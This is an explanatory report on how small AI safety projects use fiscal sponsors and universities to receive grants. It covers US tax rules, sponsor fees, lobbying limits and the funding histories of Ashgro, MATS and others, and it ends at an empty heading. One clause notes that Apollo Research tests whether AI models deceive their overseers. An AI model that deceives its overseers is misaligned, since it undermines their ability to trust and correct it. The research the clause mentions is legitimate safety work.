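# Fiscal sponsorship and university affiliation as routes to wider AI safety funding

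## What a fiscal sponsor and a host university provide

In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and manages money for a project that has no charitable status of its own, usually for a fee. University affiliation does a similar job for research groups, with a host university housing the group, employing its staff and receiving its grants. Small projects in AI safety, the field that works on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have used both. Many start as two or three people with a research plan and no organisation behind them, and a sponsor or university can let them accept institutional money that they otherwise couldn't. Much of the philanthropy they depend on comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement and donor community that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. Having a sponsor or host university may or may not bring in donors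 from outside EA.

Suppose a US foundation has promised three researchers $300,000 for a year of work, but they have no company, tax status or bank account in the project's name. The foundation needs a legal entity to sign the grant agreement, and the researchers need an employer. They could become part of an existing charity, set up their own entity and receive the money as grants from a charity, or move the work into a university.

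### From the donor to the salary

US statutes do not define fiscal sponsorship, according to charity lawyers who spoke at an American Bar Association meeting in October 2026 (Nonprofit Law Blog, *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting*, 2026). The usual terms come from *Fiscal Sponsorship: 6 Ways To Do It Right*, in which the charity lawyer Gregory Colvin and his co-author Stephanie Petit sort the arrangements into lettered models. Models A and C are the common ones.

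Under Model A the team becomes an internal programme of the sponsor. No separate entity exists to run the project, so the sponsor pays its bills directly and assumes liability for it, as Colvin and Petit explain in *The Models*, a summary drawn from the book. The sponsor signs the foundation's grant agreement and holds the $300,000 as a restricted fund, which it may spend only on the purpose for which the donor gave it. It moves a percentage into its general budget as a fee, which Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* estimates is commonly 10 to 15 per cent under Model A. It hires the three researchers as employees and pays their salaries and computing bills from the rest of the grant. One of them probably still runs the project from day to day, with the title of project director or a seat on an advisory committee, and in law acts as the sponsor's agent.

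Superbloom (2026), which sponsors public-interest technology projects, states in its terms that it owns the intellectual property a Model A project creates unless a written agreement says otherwise. A team whose whole output is code, datasets and papers should read that clause before signing, because it will need the sponsor to hand over those assets if it spins out into its own legal entity. Superbloom also accepts full legal liability for what a Model A project does. But the Northeastern guide warns that because the sponsor owns the project's assets, a sponsor's financial trouble can harm a project that has done nothing wrong.

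Under Model C, the project and the sponsor remain separate organisations. The researchers form an organisation, which need not have tax-exempt status, and apply to a sponsor. If the sponsor accepts them, the two sign an agreement under which the sponsor will make grants to the project. The foundation then pays the sponsor, whose officers sign the foundation's agreement, and the sponsor grants the money to the project after deducting its fee. The sponsor may pay in advance or reimburse expenses later, a difference that matters a good deal to three people without savings. The team's own organisation employs the researchers and runs the payroll. Under Superbloom's terms, a Model C project can keep the rights to what it makes with the grant and bears almost all the legal liability.

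NYLPI's *Nonprofit Toolkit* (2020) advises that under Model C, proposals and reports to funders should come from the sponsor, even though the researchers know the work best. Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* adds that individuals from the project may raise money as authorised agents of the sponsor, but the project's organisation should typically not raise money for itself. If it does, the sponsor is merely passing money along, donors lose their tax deduction, and a foundation has in effect made a grant to a body that is not a charity. The sponsor also has to check how the team spent each grant, so Model C rarely allows general support, the unrestricted money that small organisations value most.

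Model C solves the hypothetical team's tax problem but leaves most of the administrative one, because the three members would still have to run the organization that employs them. It suits a group that already has a company or expects to found one soon, but is a poor fit for a group that wants to start research next month.

A university's research grants office normally signs the agreement in the university's name, because researchers cannot usually bind their employer themselves. The university opens an account for the grant, charges indirect costs for buildings and administration, and pays the team through its payroll. One of the three will generally need a post senior enough to lead a grant, or a professor willing to lead it for them. Intellectual property depends on the university's policy and the funder's terms. Many universities claim patentable inventions and leave the copyright in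 academic papers to their authors, and their treatment of software falls between the two. As employer and contracting party, the university carries most of the liability, and the project must follow its rules on hiring, purchasing and research ethics. Unlike a sponsor, which takes in projects as a service, a university takes in people it wants as researchers or teachers, so the team has to suit a department as well as a budget.

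### Why funders ask for a charity or a university

US law does not forbid a foundation to pay an informal group. It makes the payment laborious and puts a tax on mistakes.

Most grantmaking foundations are private foundations, charities typically funded by one family or company. A private foundation's grant to an organisation is a "taxable expenditure" unless the recipient is a public charity or one of a few other exempt bodies, or the foundation exercises what the tax code calls "expenditure responsibility". *IRC Section 4945(h)*, a US Internal Revenue Service guide for examiners, gives an unincorporated association not recognised as a charity as an example of a recipient that triggers this duty. Our three researchers closely fit that description.

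To exercise expenditure responsibility, a foundation must look into the recipient's history and managers before making the grant. The recipient then signs a commitment to repay any money it does not use for the grant's purpose, keep its books open to the foundation, report every year, and stay out of lobbying and elections. The foundation collects these reports and files its own report on the grant with the IRS. If either party fails in any of these duties, the grant becomes taxable. In a 1977 ruling, the IRS held that a foundation had failed because it left a grant off its original annual return, even though it added the grant in a late amendment. If the foundation paid the three researchers individually to avoid these duties, it would have to satisfy a different set of requirements.

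A large foundation with lawyers on staff can handle that paperwork for a project it badly wants to fund, but a small foundation, or one making a small grant, could easily decide that the project isn't worth the effort.

Donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants, face stricter limits. According to the Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds*, they cannot pay an individual at all, and a payment to a non-charity requires expenditure responsibility. If the charity that holds the account breaks these rules, it owes a penalty of 20 per cent of the payment. A manager who knowingly approved the payment owes 5 per cent, which the U.S. Code (2023) caps at $10,000 for each distribution. Grants to ordinary public charities and universities raise none of these difficulties. However, the Council treats a scholarship cheque made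 out to a university for a student whom the donor has picked as a payment to that student, so a donor-advised fund cannot make it.

A sponsor or university therefore makes an AI safety team easier to fund. Under Model C, the sponsor takes over much of the checking that the foundation would otherwise have had to do. The arrangement only makes the team eligible for grants. A donor with an account at a large donor-advised fund provider can now recommend a grant to the team, but the arrangement gives that donor no reason to do so.

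### What it takes to form a charity instead

The team could also become a public charity itself. It would incorporate as a nonprofit in a US state, appoint a board, adopt bylaws and apply to the IRS for recognition under section 501(c)(3). The short application, Form 1023-EZ, is for organisations that expect to receive no more than about $50,000 a year, so a team with a $300,000 grant would need the full Form 1023. In 2025 the filing fee was $600 for the full form and $275 for the short one, according to *Instructions for IRS Form 1023*, an unofficial guide. Legal advice and the founders' time are likely to cost more than either fee.

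The wait is the larger obstacle. In early 2026 the IRS reported that it decided 80 per cent of full applications within 191 days, compared with 22 days for the short form, and that it was still working through full applications filed by 8 September 2025. An applicant can ask for expedited handling. *Applying for exemption*, the agency's guidance on these requests, lists several accepted reasons, including a pending grant whose loss would harm the organisation's ability to keep operating. Three people waiting for their first salaries might qualify, though the decision rests with the IRS. Recognition normally takes effect from the date of incorporation if the charity applies within 27 months, so the team can start work in the meantime, but a cautious funder may hold the money until the IRS's letter arrives.

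A tax-exempt organisation must then file an annual return, usually a version of Form 990, by the 15th day of the fifth month after its accounting year ends, which is 15 May if it uses the calendar year (IRS, *Topics for tax-exempt organizations ahead of May 15*, 2026). It must file even while its application for exemption is pending. An organisation with more than $1,000 of income from unrelated business must file another form, and many states require their own registrations.

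An independent charity with a single funder also risks legally becoming a private foundation if it cannot show broad enough support over several years. Grants to it from other private foundations would then generally require expenditure responsibility again. A sponsor with many donors and projects is much less likely to have this problem, and it can accept the $300,000 as soon as it has agreed to take the team on. However, an independent charity answers to its own board and pays no sponsor's fee.

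### Why the sponsor must keep control

US tax law lets donors deduct gifts to qualifying charities, but the three researchers are not a qualifying charity. If a donor gives $1,000 to a sponsor that must unconditionally pass it to the researchers, the donor has effectively given it to the researchers and cannot deduct it. Tax lawyers call such a sponsor a conduit.

In *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966), the IRS allowed donors to deduct gifts to an American charity that raised money for research projects at a foreign organisation. The test was whether the charity had "full control of the donated funds, and discretion as to their use". Its board approved each project before anyone solicited gifts for it and required the recipient to account for the spending. The board could withdraw its approval at any time and use the money for other charitable purposes. The charity also refused gifts earmarked so that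 the money had to go to the foreign organisation whatever the board decided.

That ruling concerns the donor's deduction. In *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), the IRS applied much the same condition to the sponsor's own tax exemption. It held that a charity may give money to bodies that are not exempt if it limits the payments to specific projects that further its own purposes, retains control and discretion over the money, and keeps records to prove that the recipients spent it properly. A Model A sponsor meets most of these requirements automatically, because its own employees do the work and it pays the bills. Under Model C, the sponsor and the project have to meet them through the approval process, the grant agreement and the reports. In *Fiscal Sponsorship Models and How They Evolved*, Colvin credits lawyers for the United Jewish Appeal, after years of negotiation with the IRS, with winning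 the 1968 ruling that opened Model C to every 501(c)(3) organisation.

Universities face a similar test. Church Law & Tax's *Private Letter Ruling 9733015* describes a university that accepted designated gifts but told donors that it kept full control of the money. The IRS cautioned that each gift had to be a real gift to the university, which had to hold an owner's rights over it, and not a gift passed through the university to a fraternity. A private letter ruling applies only to the taxpayer who requested it, but the reasoning in this one follows the published rulings.

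A sponsor must therefore keep legal control, whatever autonomy it promises. It may approve every request for years, but it cannot give up the power to refuse one, because the donor's tax deduction and the sponsor's own tax exemption both depend on that power. The donor can restrict a gift to a purpose, such as research on AI safety, but neither the donor nor the team can oblige the sponsor to pay a particular recipient regardless of how that recipient behaves. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, an offer to projects in libraries and publishing, promises lower costs and risks "without sacrificing organizational independence", but also states that Educopia keeps all legal responsibility for a Model A project, its employees and its activities. The two statements are compatible in day-to-day work, but in a dispute the legal responsibility prevails. The Northeastern guide gives the example of a community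 garden whose direction the sponsor dislikes, and says the sponsor's board can change that direction as it sees fit.

A team can negotiate how the sponsor uses its power: how quickly it approves expenses, how much notice it gives before ending the agreement, who owns the code, and on what terms the project may leave.

The IRS has enforced the rule. The best-documented example is *Determination Letter 201712014* (2017), which revoked the tax exemption of a charity that sponsored numerous projects. The charity could not confirm where money raised for its largest project had ended up, and it refused to answer questions about that project, citing the Fifth Amendment. The IRS also objected to political activity by sponsored projects and to work connected with a sanctioned country. The letter is not a precedent, and because it cites several grounds, it does not show that weak control alone would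 have led to revocation. Revocation applied to the whole organisation, so donors could no longer deduct gifts made through it to any of its projects.

Federal scrutiny of fiscal sponsorship grew in 2026. On 23 April the Treasury announced plans to revise Form 990 so that charities disclose more about the practice, while acknowledging that the term covers "longstanding and lawful structures", according to National Law Review's *IRS Form 990 Is Changing; Here's Why Your Nonprofit Should Pay Attention*. In July the House Ways and Means Committee voted 23 to 15 to advance the Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Smucker-led Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act heads to full House* (2026). The bill would make charities report their sponsorships. CBS News' *Republicans spent years targeting progressive dark money* explained that it would also tax money "improperly"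 routed through those sponsorships, at 20 per cent at first and at 100 per cent if the charities failed to correct the fault. The bill was still a proposal in October. If Congress passes it, a sponsor that fails to control its projects properly could be taxed long before it loses its exemption, so sponsors would have good reason to watch their projects more closely.

### Hosting in the United Kingdom

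The lettered models and the sections of the tax code are American. In the United Kingdom, a project without its own legal entity usually sits inside a charity, an arrangement sometimes called fiscal hosting. The charity signs the grant agreements and employs the staff. British law has no section 501(c)(3) and no equivalent of expenditure responsibility, so the distinction between Model A and Model C makes little sense for a British host. The host's trustees must still use its money for its charitable purposes, so they have the final decision.

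A US donor's gift is generally deductible only if the recipient was created or organised in the United States, so a British project with American donors may need a US charity as an intermediary. That charity has to meet the test the IRS set for X corporation.

### Four questions for each case

The first question about any arrangement is which funding it made available. A grant that a project could not have accepted without a host counts as new access to money, even if the funder already belonged to the EA community. Showing access to donors outside that community requires separate evidence, namely the name of a government agency, company or unconnected foundation that paid. It also matters whether the funder needed the host or would have funded the project anyway.

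The sponsor's fee or the university's indirect costs appear in the budget, but delayed payments, slow hiring and the hours that researchers spend on a host's procedures rarely do. For a team of three, these problems can matter more than a few percentage points in the rate charged.

The person who makes a project's decisions day to day is often not the one with authority under the grant agreement and the law. This matters when the project and its sponsor or university disagree about a hire, a purchase, a public statement or a new funder.

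A project can suffer from its sponsor's debts, a scandal elsewhere in the host organisation, a limit that all the sponsor's projects share (such as the one on lobbying), or a change in university policy. How badly it suffers depends largely on whether it can leave and take its money, staff and work with it.

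## Ashgro and other sponsors of small AI safety projects

Ashgro is a US public charity that sponsors AI safety projects under Model A, so each project is legally part of Ashgro. Jason Hepburn, known in the field as JJ, has led it since it began. He came from AI Safety Support, which coached newcomers to the field and helped some of them with fiscal sponsorship. When that group closed, commenters on *Shutting Down AI Safety Support* blamed a lack of funding and welcomed Ashgro as Hepburn's new project. A sponsor has a steadier income than a free advice service because it keeps a percentage of the money it receives for its projects.

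### What Ashgro does and for whom

Ashgro formed in 2022 and took in $75,000 that year, according to Cause IQ, which compiles the tax filings of US charities. Its revenue rose to $2.1 million in 2023 and $4.24 million in 2024, the latest year in Grantable's profile *Ashgro Inc*, also based on the filings. It spent $2.67 million in 2024 and ended the year with $3.36 million in assets, enough to cover well over a year of spending at that rate. Most of those assets were probably grant money that projects hadn't yet spent.

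Ashgro's projects are varied and mostly small. In 2023 they included Orthogonal, a theory group that ran a fellowship with three fellows and three mentors, held a retreat of about two weeks for eight people, and published 21 technical and strategy posts. AISafety.info, which Ashgro's filing calls Stampy, answers beginners' questions about the dangers of advanced AI. Another programme subsidised sessions with a health professional who understood the pressures of AI safety research, until its funding ran out. Ashgro also sponsored Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, and Apart Research, which runs short research events for people entering the field.

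In July 2025, Ashgro's *FAQs* described a suitable project as one that focuses on AI safety, is funded mainly by grants or donations, and is too small or too temporary to justify its own charity. The two examples were an independent technical researcher who has won a grant and a new policy organisation with five people. Ashgro can work with projects in most countries, and AISafety.info has a global team. In testimonials on the front page of Ashgro's website, AISafety.info's coordinator, who goes by Plex, credits Ashgro with "shielding us from bureaucracy", and Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, praises its responsiveness. Ashgro chose these testimonials, so they are unlikely to include bad experiences.

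An Ashgro job advertisement for an operations associate listed tasks that its staff had already done. They had reviewed projects' expenses, told project staff which costs the rules allowed, asked a lawyer for advice and worked out how to withhold tax from prize payments. They had also tried to find out why money from a set of grants wasn't arriving, and had to solve a cash-flow problem that the grant conditions had caused for the projects. A team with its own charity would have had to do all of this itself. The project lead is an Ashgro employee, and someone else at Ashgro decides whether the project's expenses comply with the rules.

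Depending on one small sponsor has risks too. In January 2025 Cause IQ listed Ashgro's California charity registration as delinquent, a status that bars charities from operating or soliciting for charitable purposes in the state. Charities often become delinquent because of late paperwork, and Ashgro may have fixed this since. But sponsored projects have no registration of their own, so a lapse by the sponsor could interrupt California fundraising for all of them at once.

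### What a $300,000 project pays

Ashgro usually charges between 5 and 10 per cent of a project's total revenue, depending on the project's size, number of employees and complexity. If the three researchers had to pay the fee out of a total of $300,000, it would be $15,000 at 5 per cent and $30,000 at 10 per cent.

Convergence Analysis is a US charity that does its own AI safety and governance research and hosts a handful of outside teams. Its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* lists a fee of about 7 per cent of what the project spends and a minimum expenditure of $100,000 a year. The fee comes on top of the spending, so a team with $300,000 can spend about $280,400 ($300,000 divided by 1.07) and pays a fee of about $19,600.

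SparkWell, a programme of the charity Anti Entropy, takes 7 per cent of the funds a project raises or receives, which is $21,000 here. It accepts projects for 6, 12 or 24 months and prepares them to become independent. Its members have included AI Safety Brazil and projects on farmed fish and lung disease.

Tides Center, one of the largest general sponsors, has about 130 projects. It charges 9 per cent of annual revenue, but 15 per cent of government funding because government grants involve more paperwork and reporting. Projects with more than $1 million in activity may qualify for a lower rate after their first year.

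| Sponsor | Basis of the fee | Fee out of $300,000 | Left for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro, lowest usual rate | 5% of revenue | $15,000 | $285,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | about 7% of spending | about $19,600 | about $280,400 |
| SparkWell | 7% of funds received | $21,000 | $279,000 |
| Tides Center, private money | 9% of revenue | $27,000 | $273,000 |
| Ashgro, highest usual rate | 10% of revenue | $30,000 | $270,000 |
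| Tides Center, government money | 15% of revenue | $45,000 | $255,000 |

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organisation, also sponsors projects. Its reported rates are 10 per cent, or 7 per cent above $1 million, which would make the fee here $30,000. FAS publishes no rate on its programme page, so an applicant would need to ask for a current quote.

On a $300,000 grant, the difference between a fee of 7 per cent of revenue and one of 7 per cent of spending is only about $1,400 if the team spends everything. The difference grows if the project closes or moves to a charity of its own before the money is spent. If it had spent $150,000 by then, Convergence's fee on that spending would be $10,500. A sponsor that charges 7 per cent of revenue would already have taken $21,000, and whether it returned any of that would depend on the agreement. A team that expects to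 spin out within the year should therefore ask what the percentage applies to before negotiating the rate.

The fees may also be lower than the cost of providing the services. Grantable lists Hepburn as working 40 hours a week in 2024 with no reported compensation. If nobody else paid him for that time, Ashgro's projects got part of their administration free. SparkWell received a grant from EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds within the EA community, to build up its resources. Low fees help the projects, but a sponsor that relies on unpaid work or grants may have to raise its fee later.

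Sponsors also differ in which projects they accept and how quickly they decide. Convergence Analysis asks applicants who is funding them before it arranges a first call. It wants projects that start within six months and have strong funding prospects, and it promises an answer within two weeks of the call. Tides takes applications all year but decides on them four times a year. A team that applied by 1 October 2026 was due a decision on 5 November, with a start date of 11 December. Both sponsors suit a team that already expects funding. A researcher with a $60,000 grant falls below Convergence's minimum and is closer to the kind of applicant Ashgro describes.

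### Whether a separate charity would cost less

Tides claims that a well-run independent nonprofit can expect to spend 20 to 30 per cent of its revenue on administration and overhead. On $300,000 that would be $60,000 to $90,000, against the $27,000 that Tides would charge. This comparison overstates the saving, because overhead in an ordinary charity's accounts includes rent, fundraising and part of the director's salary, and a sponsored project still has to pay for most of these itself. The sponsor's fee replaces only the costs of bookkeeping, payroll, insurance, legal advice, the annual return and state registrations, and an audit if a state or funder requires one.

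A separate charity would save the three researchers money only if those costs came to less than $15,000 to $30,000 a year. They might manage that with a cheap bookkeeper and no audit. But some work can't be outsourced, such as keeping a board informed and checking the bookkeeper's work. If that takes a researcher on $100,000 a year one day a week, it uses $20,000 of salary, slightly more than Convergence's whole fee.

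A sponsor's percentage fee grows with the project's budget, while the cost of filing a tax return barely changes. A project with $3 million a year would pay $150,000 at 5 per cent and $300,000 at 10 per cent, enough to employ its own operations staff. Unless the sponsor cuts its rate for large projects, a growing project will eventually save money by leaving.

Timaeus left Ashgro, and its grants from one major funder, which had gone to Ashgro in 2023 and 2024, went to Timaeus Research Inc. in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of grants by the large AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, includes $1,557,000 to Timaeus Research for operating expenses. A fee of 5 to 10 per cent on that grant alone would have been roughly $78,000 to $156,000. Timaeus may have left for other reasons, but the saving would have paid for a good deal of administration.

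### Who paid Ashgro's projects

Ashgro tells applicants that, as a public charity, it can receive grants from almost any source. The funder that appears most often in its records is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and one of the longest-standing donors to AI safety. SFF publishes the name of the charity that receives each grant, so readers can identify the projects that used Ashgro.

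| SFF round | Projects at Ashgro | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | Timaeus, Orthogonal | $510,000 |
| 2024 | Timaeus, Apart Research, Decode Research, AISafety.info | $830,000, plus part of a $103,000 grant shared with another charity |
| 2025 | AI Safety Camp, Medronho, Catalyze Impact and others | about $1.61 million, including a $110,000 matching pledge |
| 2026 | AI Safety Camp, AISafety.info, AISafety.com, Allelon, Gimbal | $723,000, including $82,000 in matching pledges |

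Tallinn was the only funder of these projects in the first three rounds. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him and supplied $393,000 of the $723,000. Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, so the projects' funding still came from within the existing community of funders.

The grant amounts suggest that some funders named in the tax filings are not additional sources of money. Cause IQ reports a grant of $455,000 to Ashgro from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth. SFF had recommended exactly $455,000 from Tallinn to Timaeus in the second half of 2023, with Ashgro as the receiving charity. The match strongly suggests that Tallinn's money reached Ashgro through Founders Pledge, and that counting both would count one donor twice.

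Grantable has traced other grants to Ashgro in 2023 and 2024, worth about $2.87 million, or 45 per cent of its revenue in those years. Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that housed several EA organisations and funds, gave $808,705. Manifold for Charity, which runs the funding platform Manifund, gave $273,837 for work including Timaeus's first project, AI Safety Camp and Apart Research. Open Philanthropy's sister organisation for advocacy gave $31,495. These three bodies, all close to EA, gave nearly 39 per cent of the traced total.

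More than half of it, about $1.6 million, came from Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. Both administer donor-advised funds, and the filings do not list who recommended each grant. The donors could be new to AI safety, or they could be regular EA donors with accounts there. The payments do show that sponsorship worked legally, since the restrictions on donor-advised funds would have made this money very hard for an unincorporated team to collect.

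Tallinn's own giving depended less on a sponsor, which mainly saved trouble for him and the researchers he funded. SFF's list includes $160,000 in 2025 for Augur LLC, a company, and an unconditional gift of $200,000 in 2024 to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. So he could probably have supported some of Ashgro's projects without Ashgro, though with more legal work or the loss of a tax benefit.

### Signs of money from outside effective altruism

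Ashgro's job advertisement lists preparing invoices and sending them to the UK government among past tasks. This is the clearest sign that one of its projects earned money from outside the EA community, though the advertisement doesn't name the project or the amount. An invoice suggests payment for agreed work, but Ashgro's 2023 return recorded no revenue from services, so the payments either came later or were recorded as grants. The invoices show that a small team inside Ashgro could deal with a government office that wanted a proper supplier, but they aren't evidence that Ashgro attracted a philanthropist.

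The public has given much less. Every.org, a website for online donations, passed $92,898 to Ashgro over 2023 and 2024, about 3 per cent of the traced total. Some of that may have come from people with no connection to EA, but *AI Safety Support*, a fundraising page on the site, raised money for an online conference of established and aspiring researchers, whose likeliest supporters were already in the field. The first donor listed on *The Fund For AI Safety*, the page of another Ashgro project, is Esben Kran, who co-founded Apart Research, itself an Ashgro project at the time.

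Other projects have planned to use a sponsor to reach new donors. Manifund's *The AI Safety Research Fund* describes a proposed grantmaker that would operate through a fiscal sponsor at first and try to "expand the donor base beyond traditional Effective Altruism circles". The founders hoped to attract donors ranging from people giving $10 a month to major donors. The sponsor would provide charitable status from the first day, but the founders would still have to find the donors, which they planned to do through fundraising campaigns.

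SFF has tried to push projects towards other donors directly. From 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, applicants could take some of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only if they raise money elsewhere. SFF boosted its evaluation of applicants who accepted a pledge, and one of its stated goals was to diversify the funding landscape. AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers, was the only Ashgro project in that round with a pledge. SFF pledged $110,000 at a rate of one to one, so the camp had to raise $110,000 from others by 31 March 2026 to receive the full amount. Only money from SFF's own funder is excluded from the match, so a gift from another EA donor could apparently unlock the pledge too.

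### Whether a general sponsor brings different donors

AI safety projects have also used large general sponsors, which might be a better route to new donors because they know foundations that have never heard of AI safety. SFF's records allow a partial test of this. The Hack Foundation, best known for its coding clubs for teenagers, received the grants for the AI Policy Institute and the Meaning Alignment Institute. Players Philanthropy Fund, which grew out of work with professional athletes' charities, received them for AI Standards Lab and the Tarbell Fellowship in AI journalism. In 2025 SFF recommended $1,635,000 from Tallinn for the AI Policy Institute through the Hack Foundation, slightly more than it recommended for all of Ashgro's projects combined in that round.

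Tallinn has also continued to support projects after they changed sponsors. He funded AI Safety Camp through Rethink Charity in 2021 and through Ashgro in 2025. He funded researcher Koen Holtman's group through AI Safety Support in 2023 and through Players Philanthropy Fund in 2024.

A list of SFF grants includes only SFF's donors, so the AI Policy Institute may also have raised money from people who have never given to an Ashgro project, and the Hack Foundation's standing may have helped. The records do show that a project can move to a general sponsor and still receive EA money.

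The sponsors promise little help with finding donors. Convergence lists "procuring funding" among the sponsored team's tasks. Tides offers strategic advice, financial management and human resources, but it selects projects that share its commitment to social justice, which many technical AI safety teams would struggle to demonstrate. A team that did fit might benefit from Tides's experience with government grants, since Tides has a standard rate for them and staff to do the reporting. FAS has worked on science policy since 1945, and a foundation in that area might agree to talk to an FAS project when it would not talk to three unknown researchers. FAS says that a sponsored team can "earn the confidence of funders", which is plausible, but it gives no example of a donor who gave for that reason.

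The choice between a specialist and a general sponsor probably affects the service a project receives more than the donors it can attract. Staff at Ashgro or Convergence already know what an alignment researcher does, so they can quickly judge whether a proposed expense serves the project's charitable purpose. A general sponsor has more experience with unusual grants and depends less on funding for a single field. If AI safety donors cut their giving sharply, Ashgro's fee income would fall along with its projects' budgets, while Tides would be barely affected.

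### One lobbying limit for every project

A US public charity may try to influence legislation, within limits, but it may not support or oppose candidates for office. Ashgro can sponsor non-partisan research and policy work, but it tells applicants that it couldn't sponsor a campaign to elect a member of Congress who intended to promote AI safety measures. It gives publishing a paper in support of a proposed AI safety bill as an example of work it can sponsor only in limited amounts.

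By default the tax code says only that lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, and it gives no percentage. Most public charities can replace this vague test with a formula by making an election under section 501(h). The charity may then spend on lobbying each year:

- 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of its spending on charitable purposes
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000
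- 10 per cent of the next $500,000
- 5 per cent of everything above $1.5 million, until the total allowance reaches $1 million

A sponsor that spends $5 million a year may spend up to $400,000 of it on lobbying, the sum of $100,000, $75,000, $50,000 and $175,000 from the four bands. Up to a quarter of that $400,000 may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. A charity that exceeds either limit owes a 25 per cent tax on the excess. It can lose its tax exemption if it normally spends more than 150 per cent of either limit over a four-year period.

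Under Model A, all of the sponsor's projects share the same $400,000 lobbying limit. If one project spends $350,000 supporting a state bill, the others can spend only $50,000 in total on lobbying for the rest of the year, even if they had no say in the campaign. The sponsor has to track the spending, decide who may lobby, and sometimes refuse a project that has the money and a good case. Only the sponsor, as the charity, can make the 501(h) election.

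Sharing a sponsor also reduces the total lobbying allowance, because the percentage of spending a charity can use for lobbying falls as the charity grows. Ten independent charities that spent $500,000 each could use $100,000 each for lobbying, or $1 million in total. Inside one sponsor, the same ten teams would have a combined allowance of $400,000. If the three researchers had their own charity and spent $300,000, they could use $60,000 for lobbying. Inside the $5 million sponsor, their share in proportion to spending would be $24,000, and the sponsor would not have to give them that much.

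The formula gives a lobbying limit of about $284,000 on Ashgro's 2024 spending of $2.67 million, assuming that Ashgro had made the election and that all of its spending counted. Many of its projects do technical research or teaching and have no reason to lobby, which leaves more of the limit for the few that do. The rules also exempt some research on legislation. A report can favour a bill without counting as lobbying if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions, and doesn't directly urge them to act. Ashgro decides whether a project's report qualifies, because its own tax exemption is at risk.

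A team that mainly lobbies is therefore a poor fit for this kind of sponsor. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, has a separate Action Fund under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which allows unlimited lobbying but gives donors no tax deduction. In 2024 SFF recommended that Tallinn give $1,146,000 to the charity and $1,621,000 to the Action Fund.

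## MATS, Epoch AI and Apollo Research: starting under a sponsor and leaving it

Like Timaeus, MATS, Epoch AI and Apollo Research outgrew their sponsors. MATS, which trains people to do AI safety research, spent a little over two years under a sponsor before it became an independent charity. Epoch AI, which collects data on how fast AI is advancing and why, did the same after about three years. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, left its sponsor in January 2026 to become a company. All three raised millions of dollars while another charity held their money.

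### How MATS grew

MATS began with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Its sponsor was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that works with university groups. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $195,000 to BERI for a two-month programme in which students would research AI alignment under a mentor.

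In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,008,127 to BERI for the second cohort, and in November it recommended $2,047,268 for the third. Most of the fourth cohort's money went through a second charity, AI Safety Support, the coaching group that Ashgro's director came from. AI Safety Support was recommended $1,240,840 for that cohort, while BERI was recommended $428,942 in June 2023. Open Philanthropy had already used this route for the third cohort, with three grants totalling $1,538,000 that appear in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*. In November 2023 it recommended another $2,641,368 to BERI and added $732,631 through AI Safety Support.

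| Date | Through BERI | Through AI Safety Support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $195,000 | – | $195,000 |
| April 2022 | $1,008,127 | – | $1,008,127 |
| November 2022 | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 | $3,585,268 |
| June 2023 | $428,942 | $1,240,840 | $1,669,782 |
| November 2023 | $2,641,368 | $732,631 | $3,373,999 |
| All five dates | $6,320,705 | $3,511,471 | $9,832,176 |

Open Philanthropy's support for MATS rose from about $4.6 million in 2022 to about $5 million in 2023. The student programme received nearly $10 million from this one funder in two years, though it was not a legal entity. Other donors may also have given through BERI, but MATS's own list of donations starts in 2024, so it doesn't show how much they gave in the sponsored years.

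According to MATS's *Financial Transparency* page, BERI sponsored the programme until 2024, when an independent charity called MATS Research took over. The page gives no reason for the change, but by then MATS was large enough to pay for its own administrators, which may explain it.

Independence didn't reduce MATS's reliance on its main funder, Coefficient Giving. Excluding transfers from BERI, MATS lists about $4.7 million in cash donations for 2024, 85 per cent of it from Coefficient Giving. For 2025 it lists about $20.4 million, 98 per cent of it from Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, the Moskovitz family foundation. The next largest donor was Founders Pledge in 2024, with $584,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, with $289,000. Both already funded projects at Ashgro.

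The terms of MATS's funding did change. Open Philanthropy's grants through BERI were mostly for a particular cohort. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists a grant of $23,648,000 over two years, made in May 2025, which MATS could spend on whatever it needed. The wiki marks the entry's source check as failed, but the grant is almost certainly real, because MATS received $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving that July, $20 less than half the listed amount.

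AI companies were the other new source. Anthropic gave MATS computing credits worth an estimated $35,000 in 2024, Google gave $100,000 worth in 2025, and OpenAI gave product access worth $120,000 in March 2026. These companies are outside the EA donor community. The credits are useful to people running experiments on AI models, but can't be used to pay salaries.

### Rethink Priorities' Special Projects programme

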